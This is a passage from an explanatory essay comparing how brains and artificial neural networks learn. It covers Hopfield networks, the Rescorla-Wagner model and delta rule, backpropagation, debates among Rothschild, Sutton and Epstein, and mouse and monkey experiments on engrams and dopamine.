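The weight between units 3 and 4 is 1 × 1 from pattern A plus (−1) × (−1) from pattern B, or 2. The weights between units 3 and 5 and between units 3 and 6 are both −1 − 1 = −2. Unit 3's other four weights are zero because the contributions from the two patterns cancel out.

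If the network starts in pattern A but with unit 3 wrongly set to −1, unit 3 receives 2 × 1 from unit 4, (−2) × (−1) from unit 5 and (−2) × (−1) from unit 6. The total is 6, so it flips back to +1. Units 4, 5 and 6 each receive a wrong input from unit 3, but their other two inputs outweigh it, so the network recovers pattern A whichever unit it updates first. If the network starts in pattern B with unit 3 wrongly set to +1, unit 3 receives 2 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −6 and flips back to −1. The same weights can therefore set unit 3 to either value, depending on which stored pattern the other units resemble.

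No single weight holds either memory. The weight of 2 between units 3 and 4 shows only that they agree in both patterns, which is also true of many patterns that nobody stored. The weight between units 1 and 3 is zero because the contributions from the two patterns cancel, but a connection that had learned nothing would also have a weight of zero. Without the connection between units 3 and 4, unit 3 would still receive 4 or −4 in the two cases above, and the network would still recover both patterns. The network therefore stores patterns in the sense of step 1.

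Hopfield explained why the process settles by giving each state of the network an energy, as physicists do for magnets. The energy is minus the sum, over all pairs of units, of each pair's weight times the values of its two units. It is −24 for pattern A and −12 for pattern A with unit 3 flipped, so correcting the unit lowers the energy. No update can raise the energy, and the number of states is finite. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025), in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, gave a computer-checked proof that the network always reaches a stable state. They found that the proof requires every unit to keep getting its turn to update, a condition that textbooks often leave out.

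Hopfield concluded from simulations that his network can hold about 0.15 patterns per unit. With 100 units, it recalled five random patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. Adding more patterns than the network can hold makes all of them irretrievable, unless it has some way to forget. One simple way he found is to keep every weight between −3 and 3, so that old patterns fade and recent ones survive. The network can also settle into states that nobody stored. With 30 units and five patterns, about 10% of runs from random starting points ended in stable states of no obvious meaning.

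Researchers have since raised the limit. According to Cipollina and colleagues in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025), the capacity of the newest versions grows exponentially with the number of units. They also mention a 2020 proof that the update rule of one such version is equivalent to attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different words in a text. The proof links a model of memory to today's AI, but it concerns how a network retrieves information, not how training changes its weights.

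Hopfield's storage rule supports step 1 better than step 2 because it uses no feedback. It adds each pattern to the weights once, and would add the same amount even if the network already recalled the pattern perfectly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes this as a single-shot change that is also local, meaning each weight depends only on the two units it connects. Modeling a learner that improves through feedback requires a different equation.

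### One equation for animals and artificial networks

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food. For each cue that is present on a trial, it gives the change in the cue's associative strength, V:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is what the animal predicts. α and β set how fast it learns. The cues gain strength when the outcome is stronger than predicted and lose strength when it is weaker.

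Engineers already had almost the same equation. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced it in 1960 for training artificial networks, and people now call it the delta rule:

Δw = ηx(t − y)

*Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) describes it as a step-by-step form of linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. The terms of the two equations match as follows.

| Role | Rescorla-Wagner model | Delta rule |
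|---|---|---|
| What is present | The cues on this trial | The inputs, x |
| What the learner stores | Associative strength, V | Weight, w |
| Prediction | ΣV over the cues present | Output, y: the sum of each weight times its input |
| What happened or was wanted | λ | Target, t |
| Prediction error | λ − ΣV | t − y |
| Learning rate | αβ | η |

An absent cue corresponds to an input of 0, so its strength stays the same in both equations. The Rescorla-Wagner model differs slightly in letting each cue have its own learning rate, so a loud tone can gain strength faster than a faint one. Rescorla called the delta rule "virtually identical" to the model, in a passage quoted in the philosopher Daniel Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026). The spam filter's crude rule was related to both, but it always corrected a weight by 1, while these equations correct it in proportion to the error.

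### Kamin's blocking experiment

The psychologist Leon Kamin found in the 1960s that an animal may learn almost nothing about a cue that is always followed by a shock. In one version of his experiment, the animal first learns that a light predicts the shock. The experimenter then presents the light and a tone together, again followed by the shock. When the animal later hears the tone alone, it shows little fear, because the light has "blocked" learning about the tone.

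The equation gives this result with a learning rate of 0.2 and a λ of 1. On the first trial the light's strength is 0, so the error is 1 and the light gains 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the light gains 0.16, reaching 0.36. After twenty trials its strength is 0.988. We then add the tone, which starts at 0. The combined prediction from the two cues is 0.988, so the error is only 0.012 and the tone gains about 0.002. The table shows the tone's strength after ten pairings with the shock under three kinds of training.

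| How the animal meets the tone | Strength of the tone after ten pairings |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.89 |
| With a light that is also new | 0.50 |
| With a light that already has twenty trials of training | 0.006 |

A rule that only strengthened whatever occurs together, as Hebb's idea does, would give the tone the same strength in all three cases.

The model also predicts that an animal can come to fear two cues less after further shocks. Suppose the animal learns about the light and the tone separately, until each has a strength of about 1. When the experimenter presents them together, their strengths add up to a prediction of 2. If the usual single shock follows, the error is −1, and each cue's strength drops to 0.8. Experiments have found this effect. It is better evidence for the equation than blocking is, because few people would have expected it without the equation.

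Blocking has other explanations. Pearce and Hall (1980) discuss two groups of theories. In one group, which includes the Rescorla-Wagner model, a shock that the animal already expects no longer produces learning. In the other, the animal can no longer learn about the tone, perhaps because it stops paying attention to the tone. Ralph Miller proposed that the animal does learn about the tone but doesn't show it at the test, because the light is a better predictor. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a finding that fits his proposal. If the experimenter presents the light several times without the shock after the blocking training, the animal responds to the tone.

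The Rescorla-Wagner model cannot explain this finding because it does not allow the strength of an absent cue to change. It also cannot explain why animals learn more slowly about a tone they have already heard many times with no consequence. According to the equation, those early trials should have no effect, since the animal predicted nothing and nothing happened. The textbook addresses both problems by having the learner track how uncertain it is about each strength and how those uncertainties are related. The strengths of familiar cues then change more slowly, and learning that the light was responsible can lower the strength of the absent tone. The change is still a learning rate multiplied by the prediction error, but the learning rate is more complicated.

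The equation also describes some human learning. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reviews the equation's use in research on topics including how people learn categories and judge whether two things are correlated. So the delta rule approximates several kinds of learning in people and animals well, with known exceptions.

### Predicting further ahead

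The Rescorla-Wagner model only predicts what comes immediately. But an animal that has learned that a light predicts food will also start responding to a tone that comes before the light, even if no food ever follows the tone. The temporal-difference method deals with this by comparing two successive predictions. Its prediction error is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is the total reward the learner expected from the present situation, and V(next) is the total it expects from the next one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the light has a value of 1, γ is 0.9, and the tone is new, so its value is 0. When the light follows the tone and no food arrives, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.2, the tone gains 0.18 in value, whereas it would gain nothing in the Rescorla-Wagner model.

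If γ is 0, the formula reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner error. When γ is larger, part of the target comes from the learner's own later estimate, as it did in Samuel's checkers program. Recordings of dopamine cells made the formula central to neuroscience.

### Gradient descent and backpropagation

Many learning rules, including the delta rule, are forms of gradient descent. The engineer chooses a measure of how badly the system is doing, such as the square of the error, and calculates how the measure would change if each weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the measure. For a system that only multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results, this calculation gives the delta rule.

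Such a system cannot learn some simple tasks. Suppose a unit should fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each weight must be above the unit's threshold, so that either input alone makes it fire. The threshold can't be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. The sum of the two weights is therefore also above the threshold, so the unit fires when both inputs are on, however it is trained.

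A layer of hidden units between input and output solves the problem. One hidden unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are, and the output can subtract the second from the first. But the delta rule cannot train the hidden units, because the examples give targets only for the output. LibreTexts' *New Powers of Old Networks* describes how this divided the early field between powerful networks with several layers, which researchers wired by hand, and weaker networks without hidden units, which they could train.

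Backpropagation made it possible to train the powerful ones. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated this in 1986, although others had used the same method earlier on related problems. It works in these steps:

1. Feed an example through the network and note the value of every unit.
2. Subtract the output from the target to get the error.
3. Work backwards to give each hidden unit a share of the error. The share is the error multiplied by the weight from that unit to the output, and by how strongly the unit responds to a small change in its own input.
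4. Change every weight by the learning rate, times the value of the unit where the connection starts, times the error share of the unit where it ends.
5. Repeat with the next example.

For example, suppose a network has one input of 1 and two hidden units, P and Q, which pass on any positive number unchanged. The weights from the input are 0.5 to P and 1 to Q, and the weights to the output are 2 from P and −1 from Q. The output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the target is 1, the error is 1. Multiplying the error by each outgoing weight gives P a share of 2 and Q a share of −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, P's incoming weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and Q's falls from 1 to 0.9. The outgoing weights change to 2.05 and −0.9. The network now gives 2.05 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.63, so one step has removed more than half of the error.

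Step 4 is the delta rule again. Backpropagation adds step 3, which calculates each hidden unit's share. Hidden units can therefore learn to respond to input features that nobody listed in advance, which Samuel could not get his program to do. Step 3 also makes the procedure less like Hebb's, because the change in P's incoming weight depends on its outgoing weight, which is on a different connection. Biologists would have to determine whether a brain could do anything like this.

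### Rothschild's modest associationism

Associationism is the view that we learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. It was influential in psychology until the mid-twentieth century, when many researchers came to think that such a simple process could not produce language or reasoning. Rothschild argues that modern AI has largely removed this objection.

Rothschild starts with supervised learning, which in its basic form means learning from examples paired with correct answers. He argues that the answers need not come from a person, as long as something gives the system a target to check its guess against. This is his reply to the objection that supervised learning seems too narrow to explain much, since few people learn to write poems from a set of questions and answers. He finds the same gradual error correction in three kinds of system that look very different.

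Language models learn by predicting missing words, and the text contains the answer. Image generators often learn from pictures to which engineers have added a known amount of random noise. The network learns to predict the noise, and after training it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left. Game-playing programs are harder to train, because a win or a loss comes only after many moves and doesn't show which of them were good. The temporal-difference method uses the program's own later estimates as targets for its earlier ones. Rothschild thinks popular accounts give too much credit to faster computers and more data, and too little to the ingenuity that turned these problems into ones that error correction could solve.

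Rothschild accepts the objection that any learning problem can be described as supervised if we are free to invent the targets. He says the important discovery is that so many problems can take this form in a way that works in practice. His example of one that still doesn't is that deep networks trained on observations of moving bodies do not recover Newton's laws.

He concludes that AI supports associationism because the same basic learning rule works for vision, language and games, and because it works gradually, by reducing errors. He also thinks it is no longer plausible to claim, as Peter Carruthers did in 2002, that there are "principled reasons" why connectionist models (networks of simple connected units) cannot explain structured thinking.

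It doesn't follow that people acquire those abilities in the same way. Rothschild acknowledges this. He argues about what we would learn if AI systems turned out to be good models of human learning, and leaves it to experiments to find out whether they are. He also grants that these systems train on far more data than any person encounters. Error correction might be enough to learn a language from that much text but not from what a child hears.

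Rothschild calls his associationism modest because the learning rule needs built-in structure to work. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, is built to treat every small patch of a picture in the same way, and training it to see would not be feasible without some such structure. Language models likewise depend on their attention mechanism. Classical associationist theories had nothing comparable. People may also start with built-in structure. Developmental psychologists have evidence that children are born with a bias towards certain ways of thinking about number, space and the actions of others. The success of a general learning rule in AI does not count against this, because a learner can apply one rule everywhere and still start with different structure for different subjects.

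### Sutton on where the target comes from

Richard Sutton, the computer scientist who invented temporal-difference learning, rejects the comparison between natural learning and supervised learning. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Animals see which events follow others, and they try things and see the consequences, but nobody gives them examples of the right thing to do. An infant waving its hands has no target for how they should move. Sutton thinks school is too unusual to base a theory of learning on, since animals such as squirrels learn without it.

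Patel objected that children imitate the people around them, and that much human skill depends on this. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but said such learning adds only a little to trial and error and prediction. This seems a weak reply if the question is about people, since the skills Patel meant are a large part of what people learn.

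Rothschild concedes that nature doesn't provide labelled examples. He suggests that brains may make their own targets by using each moment of experience as the correct answer to the prediction made just before it. Sutton doesn't object to this kind of learning, which he counts as prediction. So they disagree less about the equation than about what serves as the target. For the animal in Kamin's experiment, the target is the shock itself, while for the spam filter it is a label that a person supplied. The delta rule treats both the same way, because the target enters it only as a number, t.

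A language model is harder to classify. Patel suggested that it predicts what comes next and adjusts when it is surprised, much as an animal does. Sutton answered that the next word is what the model should say, not something the world does in response. Patel seems right about training, when the next word comes from a text that somebody else wrote, so predicting it is like predicting the shock. Sutton seems right about deployment, because the same prediction then becomes a choice of what to say.

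Sutton also complains that these systems stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that all learning is continual, and that when a language model is talking to people "the weights never change". The animal in the conditioning chamber has no separate periods for training and use. People do differ from most current models in this way, but the difference comes from how companies run the models. An engineer can keep applying the delta rule while a system is in use, as the makers of some spam filters do.

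### Learning by testing hypotheses

Suppose a tenant's shower sometimes goes cold. She suspects this happens when her neighbour runs a tap, so she asks him to turn it on, and the water goes cold at once. She has learned the cause in one trial. With a learning rate of 0.2, the delta rule would have closed only a fifth of the gap between its prediction and the outcome in that trial. It also has no way to choose the tap as something to test.

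In a 1988 passage Rothschild quotes, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that some learning is "a kind of theory construction", in which the learner frames hypotheses and evaluates them against evidence, rather than adjusting parameters. They thought that networks that pick up statistical patterns would fail to acquire the systematic rules that much human thought requires. If they were right, the shared equation covers only part of human learning, and step 3 is at best true of that part.

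Rothschild replies that evaluating hypotheses against evidence is partly statistical too. He makes a better point when he distinguishes the process that trains a system from what the trained system can do. Gradual error correction can produce a language model that works through a problem in steps, tries an approach and drops it. "What associationist training produces", he writes, "is not itself associationist". A trained model might find the cause of the cold water in much the same way as the tenant, without any change to its weights, so the tenant's way of learning need not distinguish people from machines. But with this reply he gives up some of the original argument. If quick learning in people and models doesn't work by adjusting weights in response to feedback, a shared rule for adjusting weights doesn't show that the two learn quickly in the same way.

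Correcting errors and weighing hypotheses are also less distinct than the debate suggests. The more complicated conditioning model, in which the learner tracks its uncertainty, comes from treating every possible set of strengths as a hypothesis and calculating how probable each one is after every trial. The resulting update is still a learning rate times a prediction error. But a scientist has to specify the possible hypotheses before the calculation can start, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were also concerned with how a learner frames a hypothesis in the first place.

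### What a shared equation can establish

A match on a simple curve is weak evidence that two processes are alike, because many processes approach a limit in this way. For example, a cup of coffee that loses a fifth of its remaining excess warmth every minute follows the same equation as learning about the light in Kamin's experiment when the learning rate is 0.2. Both close a fifth of the gap at each step, but cooling is not considered learning.

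The match between conditioning and the delta rule is stronger because it holds in more complicated cases. Coffee has nothing that corresponds to blocking, or to two well-trained cues that both lose strength after one more shock. These effects depend on adding up the predictions of several cues and sharing a single error among them. When animals and artificial networks both show these effects, it is reasonable to think their procedures are alike at the level of inputs, predictions and errors. This likeness is at Marr's middle level, but blocking has rival explanations, so even at that level the behaviour fits more than one procedure.

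The equation does not show which physical parts carry it out. Hopfield's formula for energy also describes magnets, and a psychologist can work through the Rescorla-Wagner model with a pencil. V might be the strength of one synapse or the combined effect of thousands. Hopfield similarly wrote that the Hebbian property "need not reside in single synapses", since small groups of cells with the same net effect would do. The equation also does not show whether anything in the brain carries the error as a separate signal, or whether the animal only behaves as if something does. Researchers have to record from brains and interfere with them to find out.

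## Brain experiments on how memories are stored and changed

The parity argument starts with the claims that people store information in patterns spread over many connections between nerve cells, and that repeated feedback changes those patterns. To test these claims, researchers have to look inside brains and interfere with them. Most use mice, because the methods involve altering genes and placing optical fibres in the brain.

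### Switching on a fear memory

A memory presumably leaves a physical change in the brain, which neuroscientists call an engram. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) marked the cells that were active while a mouse learned to fear a place, then switched the same cells on when the mouse was somewhere else (*Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*).

They worked on the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, the brain region that mice and people need to form memories of events. Only about 2 to 4% of its main cells are active in any one place. The mice carried a gene that turns on in nerve cells that have just been active. A virus added a second gene, for a protein that makes a cell fire when blue light hits it. A drug in the food stopped active cells from making this protein, so the researchers could choose when to label cells by changing the diet. The experiment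 had three stages:

1. For five days, the mouse visited chamber A, with the light sometimes on and sometimes off. It hardly ever froze, which is what frightened mice do.
2. The researchers removed the drug for two days, then put the mouse in chamber B, where it heard a tone and got a shock to its feet. The cells active at the time became sensitive to light.
3. With the drug back in its food, the mouse returned to chamber A for five days of tests.

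The twelve mice now froze about 15% of the time when the light was on, in a chamber where nothing bad had happened to them, and much less when it was off. Mice returned to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60% of the time. The light may have had a weaker effect partly because cells unrelated to the shock were also labelled during the two days without the drug. When the researchers shortened this period to one day, freezing rose to about 25%. When they instead lit both sides of the brain, it rose to about 35%.

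Other groups of mice rule out simpler explanations. Mice that visited chamber B without getting a shock had about as many labelled cells, but the light didn't make them freeze. It also had no effect on mice whose labelled cells made only a fluorescent protein. In the most informative group, the researchers labelled the cells active in a harmless chamber, C, and then shocked the mice in B with the labelling turned off. These mice had a fear memory, but they didn't freeze when the light activated the cells labelled in C. The sets of cells active in the two chambers overlapped no more than expected by chance.

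So activating a particular set of cells is enough to bring back a particular fear. Liu and colleagues added that the cells might not be necessary, since other parts of the hippocampus could hold memories of the same event. Later work suggests that they contribute to ordinary recall. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which silencing these cells weakened the fear response. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* (2022) describes labelled cells for one memory in several brain regions.

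These experiments only partly support the first claim. They show that the brain stores a memory across a group of cells, but the claim is about the connections between cells, and the light acted on whole cells.

### Creating a false memory

If the labelled cells hold a memory of a place, activating them during a shock should make the mouse afraid of that place. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013). A mouse explored a harmless chamber, A, while its active cells became sensitive to light. The next day it received shocks in a different chamber, B, while light activated the cells for A. It later froze in A, where it had never received a shock, but not in an unfamiliar third chamber. Mice that had the same training without the light did not freeze in A. In another version, mice that could choose between two chambers avoided the one whose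 cells the light had activated during the shocks.

The false memory also weakened the real one. Back in chamber B, the mice froze less than mice that had received the same shocks without the light. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts this, because two cues that appear together share a single error. Turning the light on in chamber B made these mice freeze more. The model predicts this too, because it adds the strengths of the cues present. The researchers considered their results consistent with an updated version of the model, but said the light might simply have disturbed the mice's perception of chamber B during the shocks.

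The method produced no false fear in mice when used in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells for two chambers overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a memory in CA1 depends more on when the cells fire than on which cells fire. If so, a pattern of active and inactive units, as in a Hopfield network, describes memories in the dentate gyrus better than those in CA1.

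### Whether brains store information at all

The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain*, denies that people store memories, words or representations of any kind. He thinks psychologists compare the brain to a computer only because the computer is the most advanced machine of their time, as others once compared it to hydraulic engines and telegraphs. He argues that computers store copies of things, but that nobody will ever find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a brain.

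Epstein supports this with a classroom exercise. He asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, then again with a real bill taped to the board. The first drawing is always much worse, although the student has seen thousands of bills. Epstein thinks that if her brain stored a picture of the bill, she could retrieve and copy it. He says instead that her brain has "changed in an orderly way" that lets her partly relive seeing a bill.

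The exercise shows that she has no accurate picture of the bill, but even a poor drawing contains information. Epstein admits that someone who had never seen a dollar bill would probably have drawn something quite different. If seeing bills changed her brain, and that change now makes her drawing more like a bill, most neuroscientists would say that her brain stores information about bills. Storing a pattern doesn't require keeping a copy of it. The spam filter keeps only changed weights, which could also be described as an orderly change. So if Epstein's argument shows that people store nothing, it also shows that the filter stores nothing.

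His best example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player doesn't need to calculate the ball's path, because he can keep moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line against the background. This is a good reason not to assume that every skill depends on a detailed internal model. But the player can see the ball the whole time, while a mouse that freezes in a chamber a day after a shock is responding to a shock that is no longer happening. The mouse's response must therefore depend partly on something inside it.

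Memories that an animal can't use are harder still for Epstein to explain. Mice forget early experiences, as people do. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled the cells that were active when 17-day-old mice got a shock. At 63 days, the mice behaved normally in a neutral chamber until light activated the labelled cells, and then they froze. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* (2022) reports a similar result for the position of an object, which mice with only weak training no longer remembered the next day. In both cases, the memory could still be activated even though the animals' ordinary behaviour gave no sign of it. Epstein could call this an orderly change that only light reveals, but that would still be a description of storage.

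He also argues that no two people's brains change in the same way when they hear the same concert, because each brain already has its own structure. This is probably true, but it doesn't distinguish people from learning machines, because two neural networks that start with different random weights will usually end up with different weights after the same training.

### Strong connections or the right connections

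Neuroscientists have long thought that brains store memories by strengthening synapses. Stronger synapses tend to have larger dendritic spines, the small bumps where a nerve cell receives signals. An experiment with hibernating mice has complicated this view.

Animals that hibernate lose many synapses but seem to keep their memories. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) put laboratory mice into a similar state for two days by activating a small group of brain cells. According to Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought*, the mice had first learned to fear a place where they got a mild shock and to find sugar pellets in a maze. More than half of the synapses in the hippocampus were gone within a day. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026),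 a statement from one of the institutes involved, adds that the firing rate of cells there fell by about 70% and that large spines were as likely to disappear as small ones. When the mice woke up, they still remembered both the shock and the maze.

A network that spreads its memories over many connections can lose some connections and still work, as the small Hopfield network did without the connection between units 3 and 4. But this can't fully explain why the hibernating mice kept their memories. The researchers kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses. These mice also lost a great many synapses, and they lost their memories. The hibernating mice had kept certain groups of synapses that the anaesthetised mice had not. In some of these groups, a single output terminal contacted several spines, and in others, spines belonging to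 the same memory sat close together. Because the anaesthetised mice also received a drug, the comparison doesn't prove that these groups of synapses preserved the memories, but they are the obvious candidates.

Kazumasa Tanaka, who led the study, told Live Science that it doesn't count against the idea that strengthening synapses is how memories form. His claim is about how memories last, which seems to depend more on the arrangement of the connections than on the strength of each one.

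Other recent studies also suggest that the wiring is more complicated than "neurons that fire together wire together", the usual summary of Hebb's idea. Uytiepo and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, used an electron microscope to reconstruct the wiring of cells that had been active during learning. These cells had gained terminals that each contact several cells, whether or not those cells had been active too, and showed no strong preference for connecting with one another. But Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, found that the more complex terminals of this kind became rarer after mice learned to fear a place. The same laboratory had earlier found that young and old mice rely on different changes to their synapses to form equally good memories,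 so there may be no single kind of change that underlies memory.

Forgetting also seems to involve the connections. *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting* (2026) reports that when new learning interferes with an old memory, some of the links between cells that were active together weaken, and new links from the later experience join the remaining ones. This is roughly what one would expect if memories share connections, as they do in a Hopfield network.

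### Gallistel on memory inside the cell

The cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel accepts that brains store information, but he doubts that they store it in synapses. He argues that animals must remember quantities. A desert ant wanders in search of food and then runs straight home, which requires it to keep track of distances and directions and combine them. Honeybees and birds remember places and times for days. Gallistel thinks the brain must store such numbers in a form that it can read back and use in calculations.

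A connection that grows stronger with each experience seems badly suited to storing numbers, because many different histories can produce the same strength. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a cue has a strength of 0.36 after two trials with a learning rate of 0.2, but also after one trial with a learning rate of 0.36. Nobody could work out the number of trials from the strength alone. Gallistel suggests that the brain stores numbers in molecules inside the cell, perhaps RNA, somewhat as DNA stores genetic information.

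One answer to Gallistel's argument is that a network can use many weights at once. A weight of zero in the Hopfield network was equally ambiguous, yet the weights together stored two complete patterns. Brains could likewise store a distance across many synapses. His argument is therefore inconclusive, though his theory could still be true.

The best evidence for his view comes from the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps time movements. If a signal always comes a fifth of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the right moment. The Purkinje cells that control the blink normally fire all the time, but after training they pause when the puff is due. The usual explanation was that the signal reaches the cell through many inputs with different delays, and that learning changes the synapses of the inputs with the right delay.

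Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets. They stimulated the fibres that lead directly to the Purkinje cell, so that the input contained no useful pattern of delays, and used a drug to block the neighbouring cells that might have supplied one. The Purkinje cell still learned to pause at the right time, so something inside it must have recorded the interval.

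Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, consider this result incompatible with the theory that synapses store memories. It is incompatible with the narrower theory that only the strengths of synapses store them. But one type of cell's ability to store an interval of a fraction of a second tells us little about how people remember their wedding or the French word for "bread".

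Mace and colleagues also discuss memories that survive drastic changes to the brain. Some insects keep memories through metamorphosis, and some flatworms seem to remember after regrowing their heads. In mice, researchers have chemically reversed the strengthening of synapses that followed learning and still recovered the memory. This last result could also be explained if the memory depends on which cells connect to which, and this pattern survived even though the connections had weakened. The hibernation study fits that explanation better than Gallistel's. If the memories had been safe inside the cells, it is unclear why the anaesthetised mice lost theirs, unless the treatment also damaged whatever was inside the cells.

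The paper concludes that memory may have no single physical basis. A memory might depend on synapses at one time and on molecules at another, or on different mechanisms in different species. This seems the most reasonable view at the moment, and it means that the parity argument's first claim is true of much memory but perhaps not all of it. If Gallistel is right, people are less like neural networks and more like ordinary computers than the argument implies, because a computer's memory also holds separate numbers that it can look up.

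### Dopamine as a prediction error

The second claim is that feedback changes what people have stored. Neuroscientists have studied this most closely in the cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other cells work and how their synapses change. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from such cells in monkeys with the error in the temporal-difference method. The monkeys received drops of fruit juice and learned to expect them after a light or a sound.

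| What happened | Dopamine cells at the cue | Dopamine cells when juice was due |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrived without a cue | No cue | Burst of firing |
| Juice arrived after a familiar cue | Burst of firing | No change |
| A familiar cue appeared, but no juice came | Burst of firing | Firing fell below normal |

The cells responded to juice only when it was a surprise. If they had simply signalled juice, they would have responded as strongly after training as before. In the third case, the firing dropped more than a second after the cue, at a moment when nothing happened, so the monkey's brain must have held an expectation of when the juice would come.

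Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether animals use the signal to learn, which a match between recordings and a formula can't prove. They repeated Kamin's blocking experiment in rats, with sugar instead of a shock. Normally the first cue would have blocked learning about the second, but the rats learned about the second cue when the researchers created an artificial error by using light to activate the dopamine cells as the sugar arrived. So the second claim is true of at least one kind of learning, and the equation from the last section seems to describe a signal in the brain as well as behaviour.

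### The rival account

Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, rather than signaling prediction errors. In their theory, an animal starts from something important, such as a reward, and looks back for what comes before it more often than chance would explain. In the prediction-error theory, it starts from a cue and checks whether its prediction was right. The two theories predict the same results in many experiments, so the researchers looked for cases where they differ.

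In one of these, mice got drops of sugar water at random times with no cue. Their dopamine response to each drop grew over the first few sessions, as the newer theory predicted. If dopamine signals surprise, the response should have stayed the same or shrunk as the mice got used to receiving sugar there.

Supporters of the older prediction-error account have replied with new experiments. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave mice extra rewards that no cue had announced, which made the cue less informative. They found that a temporal-difference model could explain the resulting dopamine signals if it represented the animal's situation properly, while the theory of Jeong and colleagues could not. Critics object that a modeller who can choose how to represent the situation can fit many results. The prediction-error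 account remains the standard one, but it isn't as secure as it was ten years ago.

Either way, dopamine helps animals learn from experience, so the dispute barely weakens the second claim. It matters more for step 3, the claim that brains and machines learn in the same way. If Jeong and colleagues are right, the resemblance between dopamine and the delta rule is partly a coincidence.

### Learning from a single event

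The word "repeated" in the second claim is harder to defend. Some cells in the hippocampus, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Bittner and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded from inside such cells while mice ran on a treadmill. A cell with no preferred spot would sometimes produce one unusually long burst of electrical activity, called a plateau potential. On the following laps, it fired around the place where that had happened. The researchers could also choose the place by passing current into the cell to cause a plateau potential there.

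A single plateau potential was sometimes enough to strengthen inputs that were active several seconds before or after it. Because the mouse was running, these were inputs active along the surrounding stretch of track. Hebb's rule can't explain this, because it requires the two cells to be active at almost the same time, usually repeatedly. This also isn't clearly learning from feedback. The plateau potential may work as an instruction to store what is happening at that moment, but the cell doesn't seem to receive a signal showing how far it was from a target.

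The result is closer to Hopfield's storage rule, which adds a pattern to the weights in one step, than to gradual error correction. So the parity argument should rely only on the weaker claim that people often learn by repeated feedback. A child may need months of practice to learn to ride a bicycle but can remember a fall that happened only once.

Even where repetition helps, the number of repetitions may be the wrong measure. Burke and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory as Jeong, found that when they made the time between rewards about ten times longer, mice learned what a cue meant in about a tenth as many trials. The delta rule has no term for the time between trials, so it predicts no difference.

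### Comparing a rule with a sound inside one cell

Animals can also change their behavior before slow changes in their synapses would have had much effect. *人脑为何比AI更灵活？* ("Why is the human brain more flexible than AI?"; 科学网, 2026), a Chinese university's account, describes a study of how animals might do this. Xu Ninglong and his group in Shanghai published it in *Science* in October 2026.

The mice heard different sounds and had to work out a hidden rule for how to respond. Once the mice had mastered the rule, the researchers changed it without any signal and watched them adapt. The correct response to the same sound could now be different, so a mouse had to combine what it heard with its best guess about the current rule.

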